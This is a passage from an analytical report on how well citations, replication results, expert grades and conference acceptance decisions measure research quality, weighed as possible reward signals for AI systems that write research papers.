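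Even if citations do fall by 14% after a failed replication, the drop is too small and too late to correct a reward based on total citations. Suppose a paper receives 24.09 citations a year for ten years, fails to replicate, and then receives 20.82 a year for another five. It ends up with about 345 citations instead of 361, a reduction of less than 5%. A reward based on recent citations would reflect more of the fall, but it would still give the failed paper 86% of the credit it would otherwise have had. Neither reward would reflect the problem during the first ten years.

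### Evidence from SCORE

More recent evidence comes from SCORE, a research programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it, and the non-profit Center for Open Science coordinated the replications. Tyner and colleagues published the replication results in April 2026. The replications covered 164 papers from 54 journals, and 49.3% of the papers replicated by the usual test, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

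In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues used the programme's data to look for signs of credibility that take less work to obtain than a replication. They compared various indicators with three kinds of repeatability: replication with new data, rerunning the original analysis, and trying other reasonable analyses on the original data. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, with a median of 0.08. If an indicator and repeatability were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.08, the indicator would pick the more repeatable of two random papers about 53% of the time.

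That median pools many indicators, so it is not an estimate for citations in particular. It does suggest that most convenient proxies are weak predictors of whether a finding will hold up. Even the three kinds of repeatability were only modestly correlated with one another (0.30, −0.04 and −0.23), so rewarding one would not reliably improve the others.

Human forecasters predicted replication considerably better, with two groups reaching success rates of 76% and 78%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). None of the programme's three automated systems was consistently effective, which is another reason to be careful with the scores from Wu and colleagues.

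Those systems predate modern language models, though. Brian Nosek, the Center's director, told Brown (2026) in the interview *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* that language models did terribly in the first round of a later competition and came close to the human forecasters in the second. A developer who wants to reward rigour would probably do better to use forecasts of replication than citations, although only a few hundred replication results exist to train or check a forecasting model.

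In psychology, economics and social science, at least, the claim that citations are unrelated to replication has better support than the claim that papers that fail to replicate are cited more. The large citation gap comes from one sample of 80 papers, where papers in *Nature* and *Science* strongly influence the result. The gap did not reappear in Raff's reanalysis, and Dougherty and Horne's estimate from 190 replications leaned in the opposite direction. However, all three analyses drew on the 2015 psychology project, so they are not independent. The margins of error are also wide enough to allow a modest relationship in either direction, and Raff's positive results in medicine and machine learning hint that the relationship differs between fields.

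Nearly all of this evidence concerns papers that had already passed peer review, so range restriction may hide a positive relationship between citations and replicability across research as a whole. But if the two are unrelated among published papers, a citation-based reward model trained on those papers will not steer a research system toward findings that replicate.

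## Citations compared with expert ratings

Experts who read a paper can judge its originality and significance as well as its rigour, so their ratings cover more of what a reward for good research should favour than replication does. The best natural test of citations against such ratings comes from the UK's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Its organisers gave Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues provisional grades for individual papers from the 2021 exercise before destroying the paper-level grades. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) compares those provisional grades with citations.

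The REF panels graded 185,594 outputs, from one star for nationally recognised work to four stars for world-leading work. Two experts scored each output separately, agreed on a grade and then discussed it with one of 34 subject panels. The grades determine how about £2 billion of funding is distributed each year, so the panels had good reason to take care. But each of the 1,000 or so assessors had to score about 370 outputs in roughly a year, which left little time to check a proof or an analysis in detail.

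### Single papers

Thelwall and colleagues analysed 87,739 journal articles published between 2014 and 2018. A few enormously cited papers can distort a field's average, so they used a logarithmic version of field-normalised citations. For a paper with c citations,

score = ln(1 + c) / (average of ln(1 + c) for the same field and year)

A score of 1 is the world average. An increase from 9 to 99 citations raises the score as much as an increase from 99 to 999.

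Papers with higher citation scores tended to have higher expert grades in all 34 fields, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, and physics, biology and medicine were also near the top. Mathematics had a correlation of 0.35. Engineering and the social sciences tended to fall in the middle, and the arts and humanities had the lowest correlations, some close to zero. If scores and grades are roughly jointly normal, the more cited of two random chemistry papers has the higher grade about 70% of the time, compared with just over 60% in mathematics.

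This is much better than the replication results would suggest, so citations do seem to reflect something that experts value. But even very high counts don't guarantee quality. No field had four stars for all of its 25 most cited articles, although seven fields came close. In most fields, fewer than half of those articles received four stars.

Average grades rose roughly in line with the logarithm of citations, so an extra citation means less for a paper that already has many. A reward proportional to the raw count would therefore exaggerate the differences between highly cited papers. Tong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by requiring the citation counts of the two papers in each training pair to differ by at least 30% of the higher count.

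Normalising citation counts by field can also weaken their match with expert grades. In *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2022), the same team found that raw counts matched the grades better than field-normalised ones in over two thirds of the fields, including computer science. They blame the field labels, because Scopus assigns a paper to a field mainly by its journal rather than its topic.

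Range restriction probably weakened all of these correlations. Researchers submitted what they considered their best work, and about 84% of the articles received three or four stars.

The 2021 results replaced an earlier analysis for *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review of the use of metrics in UK research assessment. According to Thelwall and colleagues, the earlier analysis covered about 25,000 articles from 2008 and found correlations between citations and grades of 0.7 in clinical medicine and 0.6 in chemistry, physics and biology. Most correlations in the social sciences, arts and humanities were below 0.3, and a few were negative, but those came from very small samples, including one of 15 articles. The analysis also counted a paper once for each university that submitted it. This could have inflated the correlations, because papers with many authors tend to be both better and more cited.

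### Whole departments

*The Metric Tide* concluded that metrics should support expert judgement, not replace it, partly because the two agreed poorly. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, objected that the REF exists to assess institutions, so agreement should be measured at the institutional level. For each department in the 2014 exercise, they compared the share of outputs rated four stars with the share of papers among the 10% most cited in their field and year.

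| Field | Correlation of department shares | Correlation of department totals | Median gap between the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.8 points |
| Clinical medicine | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.9 points |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 0.94 | 4.3 points |
| Biological sciences | 0.69 | 0.98 | 9.0 points |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 0.87 | 7.3 points |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.96 | 5.9 points |

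The last column gives the typical difference, in percentage points, between the share of four-star work expected from citations and the panel's figure. For comparison, about 30% of all outputs received four stars.

The correlations of totals are high but mostly reflect size, because a department with more papers will usually have more four-star papers and more highly cited ones. Traag and Waltman showed this by simulating two unrelated measures and multiplying both by each department's size. The products correlated at 0.7 to 0.8.

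Computer science is the closest of these fields to alignment research, and its 0.49 is well below the figure for physics. Poor coverage may be partly responsible, since the citation database held only 61% of the computer science outputs, compared with 95% in physics. The 2021 analysis covers only journal articles, so it leaves out conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work.

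*Faculty citation measures are highly correlated with peer assessment* (Vucetic, Chanda and colleagues, 2017) found much closer agreement in American computer science. It combined citation measures for the staff of doctoral programmes, and the combined measure had a correlation of 0.93 with other academics' ratings of the programmes. But one group of measures counted well-cited staff, which favours large programmes. Vucetic and colleagues also suspect that a university's general reputation affects the ratings considerably. Academics who rate a whole programme may not have read most of its papers.

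### Why averaging helps, and why a reward misses out

The usual explanation for why citations agree better with expert ratings for departments than for individual papers is that errors cancel out. One paper may be cited more than it deserves and another may get a harsh assessor, but these errors matter less over a hundred papers.

This is only half of the explanation, because averaging can also cancel out differences in quality. If papers were assigned to departments at random, every department would have about the same average quality, and the correlation between department averages would be about the same as for single papers. Averaging raises the correlation only when departments differ in some lasting way that affects both measures.

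Suppose that differences between departments account for 10% of the variance in both grades and citations, and that the two measures agree perfectly about those differences. Within each department, the correlation between grades and citations is only 0.2. For single papers the overall correlation is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

For averages of n papers, the variation within departments shrinks by a factor of n, and the correlation becomes

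(0.1 + 0.18/n) / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

This is 0.75 for 20 papers and 0.93 for 100. Citation counts are no better than before at picking out the good papers within a department. In mathematics, there may be little lasting difference to find, since the correlation was 0.39 for departments in 2014 and 0.35 for single papers in 2021, although the two studies used different measures.

A training reward has to distinguish between individual papers, so 0.28 is the relevant figure in this example. If a developer gave all 100 papers in a batch their average score, the best and worst papers would get the same reward, and the system couldn't learn which kind to write. Averages would be more useful for comparing two finished research systems, using 100 papers from each.

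### What the panels knew

The REF grades are not fully independent of citations. According to *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022), a report by Thelwall and colleagues on the same data, eleven of the 34 panels could consult citation figures, for example to settle disagreements between assessors. These included the panels for medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and computer science. The fields with the highest correlations are therefore ones whose assessors were allowed to see citation figures.

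Pride and Knoth (2018), in *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis*, found that correlations between departments' citations and their grades in the 2014 exercise were also usually stronger where panels had used citation data. This could mean that the data influenced the panels, or that panels asked for it in fields where it was already informative. Influence on the panels can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics panel's grades had a correlation of 0.35 with citations even though it received no citation data.

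Assessors could also see which journal had published a paper, although they were supposed to ignore journal impact factors. Two random articles from the same journal had the same grade 48.7% of the time (67% in economics), compared with about 39% if panels had assigned grades at random in the same overall proportions. A prestigious journal might therefore have raised both a paper's grade and its citations, although the assessors weren't simply grading the journal.

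### How much experts disagree

Many papers had authors in several departments, so different panels sometimes graded the same paper, and they gave it the same grade only 58.9% of the time. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since a medical panel and an engineering panel may want different things from a paper. Agreement within a panel was 98.9%, but Thelwall and colleagues attribute this mainly to panels checking for duplicates and making the grades match. They guess that independent agreement within a panel would be 86%, the figure for archaeology. They call this a weak estimate because agreement probably varies a lot between fields and archaeology may not be typical.

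Italy's national research assessment provides a cleaner test. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) used 4,560 papers that two reviewers had scored independently from 3 to 30. It compared how well citations and the second reviewer's score predicted the first reviewer's score. For single papers, both predictions were typically off by about three points. For institutional averages, the second reviewer's scores were clearly the better predictor in physics, but citations did about as well in most fields.

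Supporters of metrics could say that a citation count is as good as a reviewer, but an equally fair interpretation is that one reviewer predicts another's opinion poorly. A panel of several reviewers would be a harder standard to match than a single one. *Do they agree?* (Baccini and De Nicolao, 2015) reanalysed a similar experiment from Italy's previous assessment and found good agreement between reviewers and metrics only in economics and statistics.

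The published correlations may be too low because experts disagree with each other. Random errors in their grades weaken the grades' correlation with everything, including citations. If grades from two independent chemistry panels had a correlation of 0.6, the observed 0.57 would imply a correlation of 0.57/√0.6, or 0.74, between citations and the average grade from a very large number of panels. Assessors who look at citation counts raise the observed correlation, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

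Even that average verdict would include any mistake the whole field shares. Traag and Waltman point out that without an independent third measure, no one can establish whether citations or reviewers better reflect the true quality of research.

Citations may not be the best low-cost substitute for an expert panel. Thelwall and Yang report that in most fields, ChatGPT's quality scores, based only on titles and abstracts, correlate more strongly with departmental REF grades than long-term citation rates do. These scores can also be produced on the day a paper appears.

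### Recommendations after publication

On H1 Connect, formerly Faculty Opinions, biomedical researchers voluntarily recommend published articles and rate them as good, very good or exceptional. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these recommendations to test language models and compares both the experts and the models with citations.

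The first test compared 4,994 articles that had at least three recommendations with 4,538 that had none. The second group came from the same issues of the same journals, which largely rules out journal prestige as an explanation for any difference. The experts' choices correlated with field-normalised citations more strongly than any model's did. The best model reached a correlation of about 0.58, which means that a paper it picked had more citations than one it rejected in about 79% of pairs. However, the test was fairly easy because it left out papers with one or two recommendations. The recommendations may also have brought the papers extra readers and citations.

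In a second, harder test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues took papers with exactly one recommendation and sorted them by citations into three groups, sized to match the number of papers with each expert rating. The citation group matched the expert's rating only about 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A single expert's rating is noisy, but the result suggests that citations are much better at separating outstanding papers from ordinary ones than at ranking papers that are already good. A research system that writes competent papers would need guidance that can rank good papers in order to improve.

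Different groups of experts don't necessarily rate the same papers highly either. In the REF data, Thelwall and colleagues found that Faculty Opinions recommendations were only weakly related to panel grades in every field, presumably because so few papers had recommendations.

### Alignment papers

None of these comparisons treats alignment research as a separate field. The REF has no panel for it, and H1 Connect covers biomedicine. The computer science figures are the nearest substitute, but they combine alignment with other areas, such as databases and graphics, and leave out forum posts.

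Testing directly whether citations track expert ratings would take fairly few resources. Several alignment researchers could independently rate the rigour, originality and significance of a sample of papers and posts, without seeing the authors, venues, votes or citation counts. About 200 items would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and citations. The researchers would recognise some of the famous papers, so it would help to include many obscure ones. The ratings would also show how often alignment researchers agree with one another, which a developer would need to know before using either their judgement or citations as a reward.

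## Conference acceptance: duplicate reviews and later citations

NeurIPS organisers have twice measured how well the conference's reviewers agree by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as conference chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a larger experiment from 2021.

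In 2021, 882 papers received reviews from two committees. Reviewers did not know that the experiment was taking place. The decisions were as follows:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The 580 papers in the last cell include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.

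The committees disagreed on 107 + 96 = 203 papers, which is 23% of the 882. Together they made 206 + 195 = 401 acceptances, and in 203 of them the other committee did not accept the paper. About half of the accepted list (50.6%) would therefore change if the conference repeated its reviewing. The 23% figure is much lower because its denominator includes the many papers that neither committee accepted.

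If two committees each accept a share a of the papers and disagree on a share d, a rerun would reverse d/(2a) of the acceptances. Here that is 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or 51%.

If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of all papers, and each would reject 77% of the papers the other accepted. On both measures, the real committees were about a third of the way from random selection to perfect agreement.

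The 2014 results were similar. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, with 22 in common. Because these numbers are small, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. Annual submissions had grown more than fivefold by 2021, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become more arbitrary.

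The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights". Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Of these 54 selections, the other committee rejected 26. Training only on spotlight papers to get a stricter standard would probably make the standard noisier.

### How much of a score is opinion

NeurIPS reviewers score papers from 1 to 10. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

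score = f + b + e

Here f is the judgement that all of a paper's reviewers share, b is how generous or harsh a reviewer is in general, and e is that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After Cortes and Lawrence corrected for general harshness, the reviewer's own opinion accounted for 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation.

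More than half of the variation in scores may be specific to the reviewer. If three reviewers' opinions were independent, averaging them would cancel much of this variation, and the correlation between two committees' average scores would be 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's score at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, as 0.33. By that estimate, two thirds of the variation was specific to the reviewer, including differences in general harshness.

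A correlation of 0.55 is low enough to produce the result that surprised so many people. If average scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top 23%, a second committee would accept about 49% of the papers the first accepted, compared with about 62% if the correlation were 0.75. Many papers have scores close to the cutoff, so modest differences in opinion can reverse a decision.

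Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs about the papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. When co-authors ranked the papers they had submitted together, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time, even though they knew the work well.

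More agreement between committees wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. If reviewers must make mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence would prefer inconsistent ones, so that the same type of paper doesn't lose out every time. The same preference makes sense for training data, where shared prejudices do more harm than inconsistent errors.

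### Seven years of citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how the 2014 papers had fared by 2021. They found citation counts for all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. The correlation between the average review score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05 among accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

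A correlation of 0.22 is too weak to call good. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Very low scores were still somewhat predictive of few citations, but the difference between a high score and a very high one predicted almost nothing about citations.

Range restriction would produce part of this contrast even if reviewers judged strong and weak papers equally well. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions, mostly those with high scores. If scores follow a bell curve, those in the top quarter are about half as spread out as scores overall, and those in the bottom three quarters are about 73% as spread out. If the same linear relationship between scores and citations held for every paper, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.29 across all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted papers.

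The observed 0.05 is lower than 0.15, but by slightly less than two standard errors. Reviewers may be worse at ranking strong papers, but range restriction and chance together could also explain the result. The calculation assumes that the 680 rejected papers are typical, and they probably aren't, because nobody could trace a paper that its authors abandoned.

Answers to two other questions on the review form predicted citations better. Among accepted papers, reviewers' judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later helps a paper attract citations.

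### Why one study found 0.1 and another 0.57

More recent estimates range widely:

| Papers | Number | Correlation of scores with citations |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 414 | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected and traced | 680 | 0.22 |
| NeurIPS 2021 to 2023, accepted | 7,801 | 0.09 to 0.10, depending on year |
| ICLR 2018 to 2023, accepted | 4,920 | 0.15 |
| All venues on OpenReview, accepted | 15,002 | 0.19 |
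| ICLR 2025, spread across the score range | 126 | 0.57 |

Hoepner and colleagues produced the third, fourth and fifth rows using data from OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for reviewing. They excluded rejected papers and papers with no citations. They also suspect that differences in popularity between topics obscure the relationship. When they split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

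The last row comes from Huang and Zhou, who chose papers to cover a wide range of scores. They took 30 ICLR 2025 submissions at each score from 2 to 8, and every available paper with a score of 1, 9 or 10. Most ICLR submissions score near the middle. Huang and Zhou's reliability estimates imply that average scores were nearly twice as spread out in their sample as among ICLR submissions in general.

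Reducing the spread to that of an ordinary ICLR pool would lower a correlation of 0.57 to roughly 0.34. Keeping only the top third, as ICLR does, would lower it further, to about 0.19. That is close to Hoepner and colleagues' estimates for individual years of ICLR, which run from 0.12 to 0.19. The underlying relationship could therefore be much the same in both studies, despite their very different samples.

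Missing papers may also have affected the higher figure. Huang and Zhou began with 232 papers but could use only the 126 that had a citation, a complete set of scores and a DOI (a permanent identifier assigned by publishers). The correlation was still 0.43 among the 74 accepted papers in this group, compared with Cortes and Lawrence's 0.05. But even the accepted papers had unusually varied scores, and with so few of them the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Huang and Zhou cite an earlier analysis of ICLR 2020 by Tran and colleagues, which found correlations of 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers.

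The right correlation for judging a reward depends on the quality of the papers the system writes. A system whose drafts range from hopeless to excellent could learn a fair amount from review scores. Once nearly all of its drafts are good enough to be competitive, the low correlations among accepted papers are more relevant.

### Papers that change the direction of research

Reviewers don't seem to predict which papers will redirect later work either. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Huang's preferred measure of disruption uses the citation network to give each paper two vectors, one based on the earlier work it builds on and one based on the later work that follows it. The measure rates a paper as more disruptive when the angle between its two vectors is larger.

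Among 8,586 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and this measure was −0.003. Range restriction applies here as well, but it can't explain why accepted and rejected papers had almost identical averages, at 0.760 and 0.762. Missing papers might explain the similarity. Huang reports that 71.2% of rejected submissions never reappeared on arXiv or in another indexed venue, so the comparison excludes them.

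The measure may not capture importance well. It relies on citations between ICLR papers. It placed one award-winning paper on a method for generating images at only the 26th percentile, because later work stayed close to the work that preceded the paper. Huang suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference, and does not conclude that peer review has failed.

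Reviewers also seemed to favour some topics. Review scores for text-to-video papers were on average 27 percentile points too high compared with the papers' later disruption. Scores for papers on safe reinforcement learning, which is close to alignment research, were 9 points too low. Given the doubts about the measure, this is only a hint that a reward based on acceptance could steer a system away from safety work.

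### Who benefits in borderline decisions

When review scores don't settle a decision, an area chair has to use judgement. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 such ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025. All had average scores within half a standard deviation of the point where acceptance becomes more likely than not.

Papers without an author from one of the top 25 computer-science institutions were slightly less likely to be accepted than other papers with the same scores. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but authors may post a preprint before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint revealed who the authors were and 0.2 points when none did.

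The evidence for the overall gap was weak at first, because Ibrahim and colleagues often got gaps as large as the real one when they randomly shuffled the institutional labels. They then ran the same analysis on 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026, which they had not examined when they registered their plan. The gap there was 2.8 points, and shuffling produced one that large only about 3% of the time. They found no stable disadvantage for authors outside rich Western countries or for teams that included women.

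Area chairs may have noticed real strengths that the review scores missed, so a gap in acceptance rates at equal scores doesn't prove that they held some authors to a higher standard. If they had, accepted papers by less prestigious authors should have done better afterwards, but these papers received fewer citations than other accepted papers with the same scores. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 27 such tests, using citations, novelty and other outcomes, and found no robust evidence of a higher standard in any of them.

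This is weak reassurance, because prestigious authors may attract more citations for work of equal quality. Ibrahim and colleagues think area chairs may treat a famous institution as a sign of a good paper, which their tests might not detect. Authors also choose whether to post preprints, so trials that randomly reveal or conceal names are a cleaner test of reputation's effect.

A gap of one to three points is small compared with the disagreement between committees, but it consistently favours the same group, so it would not average out.

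### AI-written submissions

Nearly all of these results come from papers that people wrote when writing a paper took considerable effort. That is changing quickly. ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public 2027 list on its website has 1,665.

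The STOC committee is concerned that AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. It adopted several new rules as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the names of their authors, all of whom must be human.
- An author must present the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
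- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use, and reviewers need the authors' consent.

Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That may be sensible for a conference that wants speakers who can answer questions, but it makes acceptance a less direct reward for a system that writes papers, because the decision can depend on the human presenter as well as the paper. Because author names are public, reviewers also have the information about institutions that ICLR tries to hide.

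Larger submission pools could make decisions more or less reliable. If the extra papers are mostly weak, reviewers can reject them easily and agreement will rise. If many are competent and conferences don't accept more papers, more cases will be hard to decide. The 2021 experiment suggests that decisions become more arbitrary when a conference selects a smaller share of similar papers.

Some of the new submissions are very weak. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions with unfilled blanks or results labelled as placeholders in the text. One stated that all its values were simulated and needed to be replaced with real experimental results. Shah does not establish that AI wrote them.

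Reviewers are using AI too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy of limited use. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if reviewers relied on AI heavily or not at all.

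Some academics already want to give acceptances less weight. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects AI to increase the number of papers and notes that even computer scientists judge colleagues by their paper counts. He recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them.

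### Acceptance as a reward

Acceptance decisions arrive within months, while a stable citation count takes years. The STOC call for papers, for example, set a deadline of 2 November 2026 and scheduled decisions by 1 February 2027, thirteen weeks later. ICLR is an especially useful source of past decisions because it publishes rejected submissions as well as accepted ones, so a reward model can learn from both. NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors agree to release them.

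The main weakness is that each paper yields only one noisy yes-or-no decision. Suppose a developer takes one paper that a NeurIPS committee accepted and one that it rejected, and labels the accepted paper as better. At the 2021 rates, a second committee would support the label in 42% of such pairs by accepting only that paper, and reverse it in 8% by accepting only the other. In the remaining 50%, it would accept both or neither.

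A yes-or-no decision also gives a brilliant paper the same reward as one that barely passed. Average review scores distinguish between them, and ICLR publishes those too, so a developer would lose information by training on decisions alone.

A developer who submitted new AI-written papers would learn little from a single decision on each. If a paper had an even chance of acceptance, estimating that chance with a standard error of ten percentage points would take decisions from 25 independent committees. At three reviews per committee, that is at least 75 reviews.

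## Why authors cite: surveys and the wording of citations

Databases give every reference the same weight when they count citations, although authors cite for different reasons. Sociologists have two main accounts of why authors cite. In Merton's, scientists cite to acknowledge the work they have built on. In Gilbert's, from *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977), authors cite mainly to convince readers that their own claims are sound. For example, an author might cite a famous paper to defend her method even if she learned the method somewhere else.

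A high citation count means different things under these accounts. If authors cite to acknowledge work they relied on, the most cited papers are the ones that other researchers used most. Authors who cite to persuade will prefer papers that readers recognise, so a famous paper may collect citations from people who have barely read it. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Star, who argued that authors citing her classic paper on "boundary objects" tend to miss key features of the concept.

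*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) points out that anyone who evaluates research with citation counts implicitly relies on Merton's account. The studies it reviews don't fit that account very well. Up to 50% of citations were perfunctory, meaning the cited work had little or no influence on the citing authors, and up to 40% were there to persuade. Most studies of accuracy also find errors in 10% to 20% of citations, and in some of these the cited work doesn't support the statement at all.

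However, perfunctory citations don't necessarily ruin citation counts as a reward. If half of every paper's citations were perfunctory, the ranking of papers would stay the same. Bornmann and Leibel separate noise, the random scatter in what authors choose to cite, from bias, a systematic preference for certain papers. Bias is the bigger problem, as it is with errors in training labels, so perfunctory citations would do more harm if they went disproportionately to highly cited papers, as the persuasion account suggests.

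### Authors' ratings of their own references

Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors about their own references, whereas most earlier studies had third parties guess an author's reasons from the text. In 2018 the team emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015, and 9,380 of them, in 15 fields, provided data on 17,154 references. Most respondents rated how much each of two references from their own paper had influenced their research choices, from 1 (very minor) to 5 (the reference motivated the entire project).

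Among references that were not self-citations, 54% had at most a minor influence, such as an added sentence in the discussion. Only 17.6% had a major influence, meaning they motivated the whole project or shaped a core part of it, such as the choice of theory or method.

Highly cited references were more likely to have had a major influence. The estimated chance was 6.2% for a reference with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. The analysis compared references rated by the same author, so differences in how generously authors rate can't explain the pattern.

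If each paper's citations followed this curve as its count grew, a paper with 1,000 citations would have had a major influence on about 140 later papers. A hundred papers with ten citations each, which have the same total, would together have had a major influence on fewer than 80. Critics of citation counts can point to the 54%, and defenders can reply that counts understate the influence of the most cited papers. For papers with up to about 100 citations, which is most papers, Teplitskiy and colleagues found little difference in many fields, and they consider the raw count a reasonable proxy for influence there.

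The REF data suggested the opposite correction, since expert grades rose only with the logarithm of citations. Both findings can be right because influence and quality differ. A developer should give the most cited papers more than proportional credit to reward influence, and less than proportional credit to reward quality.

Only 15% of the people contacted finished the survey, and none of its 15 fields was computer science. It sampled papers evenly across the range from barely cited to highly cited, but real reference lists contain a larger share of highly cited papers, so the share of empty citations in a typical list may be a little below 54%. Authors may also misremember what influenced them three years earlier.

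### Showing or hiding the citation count

Teplitskiy and colleagues built an experiment into the survey to test whether a high citation count changes how people judge a paper. Only a random 15% of the questionnaires showed the reference's citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year. Respondents then rated the reference's quality relative to other papers in the field, on a scale where 50 meant a typical paper.

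Displaying citation counts lowered the ratings of papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking, by 2.9 points for overall quality, 3.7 for novelty and 4.9 for generalisability. Ratings of papers in the top half barely changed. Authors rated the significance of top-half papers 4.5 points higher than that of bottom-half papers when counts were hidden, and about 8.5 points higher when counts were displayed.

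These effects are small, but the respondents had already cited the papers, and many probably knew roughly how famous the papers were. The effect on someone choosing what to read from a list of search results could easily be larger.

Ratings of validity fell by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Teplitskiy and colleagues offer two explanations. The optimistic one is that researchers judge validity by fairly fixed methodological standards, and the pessimistic one is that researchers don't think citation counts reveal much about validity. The pessimistic explanation would fit the weak link between citations and replication.

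The experiment shows only that citation counts affect opinions. The evidence for the rest of the chain is correlational. Respondents knew the contents of highly cited papers better, and had discovered them earlier in their projects and more often through colleagues or talks. If the whole chain is causal, some highly cited papers are influential partly because they are highly cited. Cumulative advantage would then produce real influence as well as empty citations, and a developer couldn't treat that influence as independent evidence of quality. Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that underlying differences in quality still matter more, because the experimental effects were modest.

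### Inferring intent from the text

Surveys can't cover millions of citations, so researchers train classifiers to infer citation intent, the purpose a citation serves, from the surrounding text. Human annotators label a sample of citing sentences, and the classifier learns to predict the labels.

Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, describe the two standard datasets. Jurgens and colleagues released ACL-ARC in 2018, with about 2,000 citations from papers on language processing sorted into six categories. Cohan and colleagues released SciCite in 2019, with about 11,000 citations from several sciences and only three categories. The citation index scite uses another set of three: supporting, contrasting and mentioning. Here is how the schemes would probably label three invented sentences:

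| Sentence | SciCite | ACL-ARC | scite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We train our monitor with Okafor's method." | Method | Uses | Supporting |
| "Unlike Okafor, we find that larger models lie less often." | Results comparison | Compares or contrasts | Contrasting |
| "Several groups have studied lying in language models (Okafor, 2021)." | Background | Background | Mentioning |

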